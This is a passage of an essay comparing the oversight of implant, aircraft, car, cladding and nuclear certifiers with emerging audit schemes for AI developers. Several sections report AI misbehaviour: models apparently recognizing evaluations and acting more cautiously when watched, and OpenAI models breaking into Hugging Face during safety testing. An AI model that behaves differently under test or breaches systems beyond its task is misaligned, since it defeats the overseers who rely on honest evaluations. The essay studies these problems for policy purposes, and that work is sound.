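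French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. In February 2021, the Aix court held TÜV responsible in a separate case, the first appeal ruling to do so according to the court's own statement (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021)). More than 13,000 women were to receive €3,000 each, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). That May, the Paris appeal court, which had taken over the original Toulon case, also held TÜV liable, but only for part of the period (Cour d'appel de Paris (2021)).

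In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duty of vigilance. It accepted that the mismatch between gel and implants was an obvious anomaly that called for an unannounced visit. But it sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon, because the Aix court had made TÜV pay for harm from implants certified since April 2001. The fraud began only in late 2002, and the first audit that should have exposed it took place in November 2004. Some victims have won larger sums. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports awards of about €7,000 to €37,000 to a group of 13. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two more French rulings against TÜV, both from 2024.

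The German and French courts applied the same EU rule to different facts. The German courts in Schmitt's case understood that TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records. The French courts had the statements that TÜV's auditors had given to criminal investigators. The auditors described checking the supply of raw materials as one of the first steps in a surveillance audit, and they had checked PIP's purchasing department.

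TÜV argued that PIP bought materials for many products and held stocks, so matching gel to implants would have been complicated and worth doing only if something already looked wrong. This argument is harder to accept for a year in which PIP bought no approved gel at all. TÜV also said that until 2007 PIP's reported rupture rate, around 0.04 percent, was in line with other manufacturers', which is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the ruptures should have alerted TÜV.

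### Surprise visits, and the plan to limit them

The EU replaced its old directive with the Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied since 2021. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test a sample of what they find. For the riskiest devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials matches the number of finished products. As a general rule, a lead auditor can't audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. These rules would have made PIP's fraud much harder to hide, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

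The regulation also created a backlog of devices awaiting certification. The EU has extended the deadlines for moving devices to the new rules several times because notified bodies could not keep up, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*. Certification delays can also keep safe devices from patients.

On December 16, 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening its medical device rules. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission issues proposal to simplify medical devices regulations* (2025) reports that notified bodies would make surprise visits only "for-cause", carry out routine audits less often, and do more of them remotely. Certificates now last at most five years. The UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* explains that most would have no end date under the proposal, though notified bodies would still carry out reviews based on risk. Manufacturers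 had campaigned to remove the end dates. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) notes that the proposal does not specify how often the reviews would take place.

PIP's history gives some support to the case against expiry dates, since TÜV renewed its approvals in 2004, 2007 and 2009, all during the fraud, without exposing it. The limit on surprise visits is more worrying. TÜV's defence was that it had no cause for suspicion, and a manufacturer that hides its fraud well will give its certifier none. Many government inspectors work in a similar way. Raji and colleagues found that public inspections in the United States tend to follow a complaint or an estimate of risk, but those inspectors don't depend on the company for their fees.

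Notified bodies would also need access to information that might give them cause to act. Their trade group has asked for access to Eudamed, the EU's medical device database, for this reason, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*.

The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's plan (RAPS, *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). The rules will change only if both the Parliament and the Council, where the member states sit, agree (European Parliament, 2025).

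### The 737 MAX

An American aircraft needs a certificate from the FAA, but the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking. The FAA authorizes a company such as Boeing to set up a unit whose members approve designs and test results on the agency's behalf. It does this because it doesn't have enough engineers to examine everything, and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best. But those engineers depend on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived undue pressure.

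MCAS, the software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes, automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing first described to the FAA a design in which MCAS could move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. At low speeds, a faulty reading from a single sensor could now set it off.

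The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing a change to MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Those officials let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In both of the plane's fatal crashes, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly because of a bad sensor reading.

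Delegation made it easier for Boeing to understate the risk, but a government engineer working from the original description would also have assessed the wrong system. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any changes to them, and gave the FAA more control over who works in the delegated units. The FAA had already taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing these certificates in alternate weeks.

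### Volkswagen's defeat device

Regulators used to measure a new car's emissions mainly in a laboratory, where the car followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. Volkswagen wrote software for its diesel cars that detected the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars, taken on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had paid for the work. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted roughly 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty equipment was unlikely to explain the Volkswagen results.

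The researchers didn't know why the Volkswagens' emissions were so high. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulators tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. Federal and state officials then withheld approval of the company's 2016 diesel models, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had that software.

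The back-checks that worked in Gujarat would have failed here, because a second laboratory running the same test would have got the same clean result, however honest and well paid its staff were. The researchers succeeded because they used conditions that the software did not recognize as a test. Since 2017 the EU has required road measurements for new car models as well as the laboratory test.

### Grenfell Tower

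A fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. It spread up the outside of the building through plastic-cored cladding panels made by the American company Arconic. In its final report, published in September 2024, the public inquiry blamed the manufacturers for dishonesty and several certifiers for making that dishonesty easy.

Builders could rivet Arconic's cladding panels flat to a wall or fold them into boxes called cassettes. Arconic had test results from the mid-2000s showing that cassettes burned far more fiercely than riveted panels, but it withheld the results from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private certifier. In 2008 the BBA issued a certificate that did not distinguish between the two forms. The inquiry into the fire at Grenfell Tower, which had cassettes, found that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger, and that the BBA had been incompetent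 and too ready to accommodate its customers.

In 2014 the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory, tested a wall containing insulation made by Celotex. Celotex had placed fire-resistant boards at critical points in the wall. The BRE's report did not mention them, so a reader would have believed that an ordinary wall with this insulation had passed. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the BRE had been complicit.

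The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) had accredited both organizations. According to the inquiry, its assessments lacked rigour and relied too heavily on the organizations being candid. UKAS had the same weakness as the certifiers it accredited, which suggests that another layer of checking adds little if checkers rely on what the organizations they check choose to disclose.

The inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator issue the certificates itself. It also wanted manufacturers to hand over a product's full testing history, and each certificate to include all the test results supporting it. Under such a rule, Arconic could not have lawfully withheld its bad results. In February 2025 the British government agreed to create a single regulator but declined to let it certify products, arguing that doing so would give the regulator a conflict of interest. A regulator might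 indeed be slow to admit that it had certified a dangerous panel.

### When the product changes

Grenfell's cladding also contained a small amount of insulation from a third company, Kingspan. A wall with Kingspan's K15 insulation had passed a fire test in 2005. The company changed how it made K15 in 2006 but kept using the 2005 result to sell it until 2020, even though walls with the new version did very badly in later tests.

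Certification schemes normally require a manufacturer to report changes that could affect safety, and the certifier decides whether to test again. This works for a heater, whose design might change every few years, and factory visits can catch some unreported changes. It works less well for software, because a company might update a product every month and can't wait for a new assessment each time.

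One solution is to approve a range of changes in advance. Under the EU's proposed reform, a manufacturer could agree a "predetermined change control plan" with its notified body and then make the specified changes without notifying anyone first, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices that use AI. In each plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will test them and what could go wrong.

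Suppose a heart monitor's software detects 95 percent of dangerous rhythms when a notified body certifies it. Its update plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software on new patients' data as long as detection falls by no more than 1 percentage point. If the manufacturer compares each version with the one before, ten updates could lower the rate to 85 percent without breaking the plan. Comparing each version with the certified one instead would keep the rate at 94 percent or higher. The manufacturer would also need new test cases for each version, as an AI developer does.

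In the EU, devices like this will have to satisfy the AI Act as well as the medical device rules. The Commission had proposed exempting them from most of the act, but Parliament and the Council decided against it in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz.

A certificate can also state the conditions under which it holds. Brundage and colleagues propose that the findings of an audit of an AI developer should lapse automatically once a key assumption no longer holds. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-changing things, such as safety culture, with a new review after each major release or serious incident and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. With automatic lapsing, Kingspan's 2005 fire test would have stopped counting in 2006, provided that Kingspan had reported the new formula or an inspector had noticed it.

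## How does checking an AI developer differ from checking accounts, reactors or products?

If a fire test should lapse whenever a company changes its insulation, then by the same rule many tests of AI models would lapse within weeks, because developers change the models so often. AI developers also differ from the older industries in other ways, and each difference weakens some precedents more than others.

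### No common unit

An auditor can add a $3 million error in sales to a $2 million error in inventory and compare the total with a threshold. The NRC can compare a faulty pump with air in a pipe by estimating how much each raises the chance of core damage. But AI evaluators have no accepted way to add a model's score on a hacking test to its score on a deception test, or to convert either score into the chance of a disaster.

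Even a single test can be hard to interpret. OpenAI (2025) tested how often two of Anthropic's Claude models made up facts. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini models declined less often but gave more false answers. Which behaviour is safer depends on what people use the model for.

Tests also become less useful over time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, warns that if every model scores 95 percent on a test, companies may have trained their models on it. Harder tests are expensive. The testing company EquiStamp received a request to build one from serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them could cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

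The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has called the science "too nascent" to certify that a system is safe. An AI developer therefore can't yet get the equivalent of an unqualified audit opinion on its models' safety. This limits compliance reviews less, because they don't depend on how much risk a given score represents. Measures used in finance and nuclear power also depend on judgement, as Enron's audit and the risk estimate for the Davis-Besse nuclear plant showed.

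### Findings that go out of date

Accounts describe a year that is over, so an accurate audit of 2025 will still be accurate in 2027, but an AI developer can change its model or its safeguards the week after a reviewer leaves. Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's models in the summer of 2025, and by the time the results came out in late August, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.

Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days to test a new model before its release, down from weeks. They often have to share a single connection to the model, and their use of it is capped. A report on outside assessments by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, leaves the timing and depth of these assessments largely to the developers.

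This difference causes the most trouble for product certification. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, before any release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that a model with bad aims could do harm while its developer is still training it, so release is no longer the important barrier.

Resident inspectors at nuclear plants are a better precedent because they are on site all year. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

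Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports objections from two critics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects evaluators with a desk and a badge to make friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle, calls the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". NRC inspectors run this risk too, although the company they inspect doesn't choose them. But Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. It would be hard to give auditors that access while keeping them at a distance from the staff.

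### Models that recognize a test

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card (safety report) that OpenAI released with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 described more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect when they were being tested, but a model may learn to recognize tests during training without anyone intending it. The test results can then mislead an honest developer as well as its verifier.

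In August 2026, the research organization Transluce reported an experiment in which it gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work at an AI company. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognized the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models.

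Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is checking, much like the road tests that caught Volkswagen. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Such samples are also unlikely to include many of the rare requests that matter most, such as a capable person asking for help with a biological weapon.

Verifiers could at least repeat Transluce's comparison on each new model. If the model behaves much better with users who seem to be testers than with users who seem to be customers, its other test results probably overstate how well it behaves. A small gap would be weaker evidence that those results are accurate, since the model might have recognized both versions as tests.

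### What a clean record proves

Safety frameworks mostly concern disasters that have not happened, and a record without disasters gives only an upper bound on their rate. If disasters occur at a steady average rate of *r* per operating year, the chance of seeing none in *N* operating years is e^(−*rN*), which falls to 5 percent when *rN* is about 3. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*N*.

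The two industries below are invented, with sizes loosely based on advanced AI and American nuclear power:

| | Young industry | Old industry |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 developers | 100 plants |
| Years without a disaster | 4 | 40 |
| Operating years (*N*) | 40 | 4,000 |
| Upper bound for each developer or plant (3/*N*) | 7.5% a year | 0.075% a year |
| Upper bound for the whole industry | One disaster every 16 months | One disaster every 13 years |

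The young industry may be far safer than this, but its record is too short to show it. Even 40 clean years don't prove much about the old industry. A hundred plants would have to run for 300 years without core damage to show, on that evidence alone, that each reactor's yearly chance of core damage was below 1 in 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that the rate is constant. Reactors change slowly, but a developer's early years with weaker models provide little evidence about its current models. If only the latest year is relevant, the young industry has just 10 operating years to count. The upper bound is then 0.3 disasters a year for each developer, or three a year for the whole industry.

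This weakens any argument that developers need less checking because nothing terrible has happened. The NRC's case for cutting inspections is stronger because it also relies on counts of lesser events. AI developers could collect similar figures on near misses. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI identified six new incidents and, in September 2026, published a plan for reporting them, with outside auditors for the more complex ones. The plan is voluntary, so a developer that reports many incidents may just be more honest than one that reports few. Inspectors would need access to internal logs to tell whether it had more incidents or only reported more of them.

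### Six developers and very few verifiers

The six companies in the White House accord each have until the end of the year to hire an auditor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies have until January 31 to put minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place, so some auditors may arrive first.

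Auditors of AI developers will need rare skills. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match each role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. People with those skills often come from the developers or have close ties to them. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR, the group that investigated the break-in. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that former employees are well suited to the work. Some White House officials think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies. Huo (2026) notes similar doubts about the evaluators' independence in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, even as Anthropic and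 OpenAI use them more.

A small market also makes an auditor more dependent on each client. An audit firm with 100 clients paying equal fees loses 1 percent of its income if one leaves, while a firm with three loses a third. Refusing developers' money doesn't fully remove this dependence. METR says it takes no funding from the leading developers, but it still needs access to their models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR employee, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side" because companies give this access voluntarily.

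Assigning auditors at random would help less than it may have in Gujarat, because there are so few of them. Researchers also could not expect a clear result from repeating the Gujarat experiment on six developers. The PCAOB's practice of withholding company names would not protect anyone either, since readers could easily guess which of the six was "Company A".

Scarcity could also make verifiers stronger, because a developer that needs an approved auditor and can't easily find another has to put up with a strict one. For this to work, someone must decide who is qualified, as OSHA does for testing laboratories. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a large accounting firm with a specialist AI evaluator. With many other clients, the accounting firm would depend less on the developer's business. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between developers and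 auditors, in either direction. This would reduce conflicts of interest but make qualified people even harder to find.

### Letting verifiers in without letting secrets out

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has a working model, whereas an accountant who copies a bank's ledger hasn't taken the deposits. Homewood and colleagues also worry that a developer's training know-how and the weak points in its defences could leak.

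Banks and cloud services have dangerous secrets too, and private firms routinely review their security. Homewood and colleagues collect precautions from these and other sensitive industries. The company under review can vet reviewers much as it vets new employees, log every file they open, and divide the work so that each reviewer sees only part of the material. Reviewers can read the most sensitive documents in a special room, with an escort and without taking copies away.

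For example, a team checking whether a developer ran its biological weapons test might need only the date, the result and the decision that followed. One biologist with security clearance could read the questions on site and tell the rest of the team whether the test was serious. Brundage and colleagues propose dividing access in this way, with a strict nondisclosure agreement for the few who see everything. They also suggest using AI to summarize material that is too sensitive to share, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

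These precautions should make most compliance reviews safe enough, because reviewers seldom need a copy of the weights. A review may even improve security by finding weaknesses. Anthropic already has outside certification for its information security, and OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls.

What evaluators can publish is harder to settle. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over outside evaluators' publications because they fear the findings could reveal trade secrets. Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question". A company could reduce suspicion about its redactions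 by letting evaluators say publicly whether any had hidden a bad result.

HSBC's monitor and INPO's evaluators also worked in secret. But secrecy at AI developers also removes a backup that has worked elsewhere, where outsiders with no official role noticed what the official checkers missed. Two academics used public price data to expose the Nasdaq dealers, but outsiders have no comparable record of how AI developers use their models internally.

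### Would one accident hurt every developer?

Some evidence suggests that AI developers see a shared risk in one another's accidents, as INPO's founders did. On September 15, 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The three were also discussing a joint body to test models before release. But Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) traces those discussions to a July essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, so the break-in may not have prompted them.

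Developers have another reason to care how their rivals behave. Homewood and colleagues point out that some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released. One careless release could therefore loosen other companies' safety limits, so a careful developer would benefit if someone checked its rivals.

The evidence against a shared fate seems stronger. A business that no longer trusts one AI developer can switch to another, so an accident at one developer could help its rivals, whereas nuclear utilities in separate regions couldn't take one another's customers. The threat of a general shutdown is also weak. President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" in September and opposed new guardrails. In this respect AI looks more like banking than nuclear power. A disaster that killed thousands of people might change that, but developers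 may not spend much now to prevent a backlash they doubt will come.

### When developers test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried a limited form of peer review. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some outer safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that the Claude models were as good as its own o3 at keeping a password secret, but less resistant to jailbreaks. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but found "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse.

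Unlike INPO's members, the companies published unflattering results about each other and themselves. But they examined only models, whereas INPO also examines how a plant's managers and staff work. The tests could also miss a rival's particular weaknesses. In one test, OpenAI reused prompts that its testers had developed by attacking specific models, and warned that other models might fail in different ways.

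The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes talks between the two companies in 2026 over a more formal arrangement for a new round of tests. The deal would have been legally binding and covered only models already on sale, and neither company would have kept the other's data, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the story. The companies reached the contract stage but then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, according to coverage quoted in Ehsan's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*.

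Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests some possible reasons. Testers learn where a rival's model is weak and could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation. These worries seem less serious for models that anyone can already pay to use. Ehsan's point about liability is more convincing. If a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing, the warning could become evidence in a lawsuit. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Elon Musk proposed in July that rivals review models before release. Musk has said that the liability "would be enormous". The prospect of a lawsuit would make companies take warnings seriously, but it also gives them a reason not to ask for them.

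Competition law may be a smaller obstacle. Lehane told reporters that the three companies didn't need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety, though two senators have proposed a narrow one. He cited airlines, which share safety lessons even though they compete for the same passengers. AI developers could probably share incident reports too. Letting a rival's engineers inspect the company would be a much bigger step. Even in the nuclear industry, Peach Bottom's owner yielded to its peers only after the NRC had shut the plant.

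## Which features have AI auditing schemes taken from these precedents?

While AI developers were discussing whether to test one another's models, governments began arranging for outside auditors to check them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers plans from state and federal lawmakers, the White House and AI companies. The schemes adopted so far borrow quite different features from the older industries.

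The White House accord of September 29, 2026 most resembles the precedent from corporate finance. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls over a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator that also checks them, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. A large listed company has the same four layers for its accounts. Jay Clayton, who leads the government task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies, used to chair the SEC.

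According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 2028, each developer must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and hire an auditor to check its compliance. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

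Two California laws regulate AI auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. Virginia's HB 797 so far only requires a legislative commission to study how to license auditors and make recommendations, and lawmakers may consider a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

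The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories must normally have independent evaluators test each of these models, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators.

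| | White House accord | Illinois | California | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The companies, which have agreed to develop best practices together | The law lists topics; each developer writes its own framework | A state agency sets criteria for auditors, who propose their own methods | Independent experts drafted the code; each developer writes its own framework |
| Who chooses and pays the verifier | The developer | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer |
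| What the verifier can see | Not specified | All materials "reasonably necessary", under the developer's security rules | Not specified | Enough of the model to test it properly |
| Who oversees the verifier | Nobody outside the company | Nobody | The state agency, which can remove auditors | No licensing body, but the Commission can have a model tested itself |
| What the public sees | Not specified | A summary and a redacted copy of the audit report | A list of registered auditors, but not their findings | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to control the risk |
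| What follows a bad finding | The board committee sees that the company fixes the problem | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Nothing automatic; a court can consider the audit as evidence | The Commission can restrict a model and fine its developer |

### Frameworks that bind the developers who wrote them

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer breaks the law if it violates its own framework. The closest precedent is nuclear power, where an operator that ignores its own safety procedures breaks federal rules. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also decides whether a plant is safe enough to run. The Illinois act instead lists ten topics that a framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities and the security of model weights, and lets the developer decide how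 strict to be on each.

A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can then see whether a rule has become weaker, but nobody has to approve the change.

The yearly audit covers compliance, not adequacy. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, much like the auditor's opinion on controls that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires. But the AI law doesn't say whether the auditor must give reasonable or limited assurance.

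The auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, that phrase refers to an established set of rules. Nobody has written an equivalent for advanced AI, although an accounting firm could adapt ISAE 3000, the general standard for non-financial claims.

California came closer to creating a body that could write a standard for AI audits. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have set up an AI Standards and Safety Commission and provided for audits against an "advanced safety standard". The final law gives the remaining work to the existing Government Operations Agency. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, a mix that resembles the committees that write product standards.

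Under the accord, the six companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the accord leaves them free to define the scope of their own oversight (Wheeler's *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026)). Stan reports that the companies have until December 31 both to hire their auditors and to form the internal teams that check their controls. Some auditors may therefore find a team that is only a few days old, whereas an accountant at a listed company normally finds controls with a record to test.

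The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes a federal framework proposed by OpenAI because its main requirements, including audits, depend on prerequisites it does not state. Illinois will have a similar problem if its audits start before anyone has agreed how to do them.

### Developers still choose and pay their auditors

None of these schemes assigns auditors or pays them from a common pool, both of which researchers did in Gujarat. Illinois forbids a developer and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and bans fees that depend on the audit's result. California's law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has a similar rule on fees and allows payment at "reasonable market rates".

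Under these rules, a developer can't pay a bonus for a clean report, but it can still hire a different auditor after a bad one. Illinois also sets no minimum term for an auditor and doesn't require developers to change auditors after a few years.

Illinois does use pooled fees to cover the state's cost of administering the law. Each large developer must pay a share, so an agency will already be collecting money from every company that needs an audit. Legislators could have funded the audits the same way. They may have wanted developers to find their own auditors because so few firms are qualified, but auditors still have an incentive to please the developers who pay them.

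### Access without a right to keep notes

Illinois gives auditors stronger access than most outside testers get today. Developers must let them see all the material they reasonably need, including the full text of anything published with redactions. But the law does not explicitly let auditors run tests on a model or interview employees, as monitors usually can.

Illinois lets developers make auditors work on company premises and forbid them to take notes, copy documents or remove anything. This protects dangerous information, but an auditor without notes can't easily show afterwards what it checked. PCAOB inspectors judge an audit by reading the auditor's file. California's agency will have to consider poor documentation when deciding whether to suspend a verification organization, so an auditor that accepted the strictest Illinois terms might have trouble there.

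The EU code concentrates on testing models and requires outsiders to examine them. Signatories must also assess, at least once a year, whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, but they may do this themselves.

### Who audits the AI auditors?

The head of Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, asked that question (Desai's *Schellman CEO* (2026)). Schellman could gain from rules that favour accredited firms like itself, but there is a real gap, since neither the accord nor the Illinois law has an equivalent of the PCAOB.

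The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to the Illinois and California bills, compares AI auditors with the big accounting firms, which risk their reputation on every audit opinion. It cites Arthur Andersen's collapse as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor. But fear for its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts, and EY survived the fraud at Wirecard, whose accounts it had audited.

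California has borrowed the PCAOB's requirement that auditors register. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out a "covered" audit, one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, must register with a state agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that members of the public will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the state's accountancy board investigates instead.

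Under SB 813, the agency must also write procedures for suspending or dropping a verification organization, and must consider conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity. The closest precedent is OSHA's recognition of testing laboratories, because in both, a government decides who is competent without doing the tests itself.

California left out routine inspection of the auditors' work. Registration keeps out people who can't meet the requirements, but complaints are a poor way to find a lenient auditor because the developer is happy with the result and hardly anyone else sees the file. The agency could add inspections when it writes its rules. Employees of audit firms may also expose some bad work, since AB 1405 protects those who report it.

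The legislature also weakened the limits on auditors moving to and from the companies they audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Under the final law, auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it, and may not take on an audit if a relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor could therefore join the company soon after signing its report, and the hope of such a job can influence an auditor before any negotiations begin.

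SB 813 states that developers don't have to hire a verification organization, so they could bypass California's registry even if the state runs it well. Illinois requires audits, but its law doesn't require the auditor to be on any state's registry. An auditor that California removed from its registry could still work for a developer under the Illinois law if it met that law's tests of competence and independence.

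### Signatures and published reports

In Illinois, the lead auditor must sign the report to certify its results. Auditors registered in California must give the client a signed statement that they followed the state's rules. Neither law requires the developer's chief executive to sign a certification like the one Sarbanes-Oxley requires. Illinois forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, except those made reasonably and in good faith, but an executive who doesn't have to sign anything has less reason to ask whether such statements are true.

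The leaders of the six companies signed the White House accord, a promise about the future that President Trump called "morally binding". An officer certificate, by contrast, applies to a particular report, so investigators can later check that report against records from the period it covers.

Illinois does better on publication, requiring far more disclosure than the public got from INPO's evaluations or the HSBC monitor's reports. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which must include the auditor's methods, conflicts of interest and team members.

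The developer makes the redactions itself, though it must describe and justify them. The law entitles the state's emergency management agency and attorney general only to a redacted copy, although they may hold an unredacted one obtained another way. The developer can therefore withhold a sensitive passage from the officials who would decide whether it shows a violation.

The accord's four layers include reports to a board committee but no public reports. A separate White House framework covers voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but would not say whether they would publish it.

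### Small fines and no power to expel

A bad audit in Illinois can lead to a penalty only if the attorney general sues, and nobody else can sue under the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a first violation, that maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.002 percent for one with $50 billion. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be up to $1.5 billion for the larger developer.

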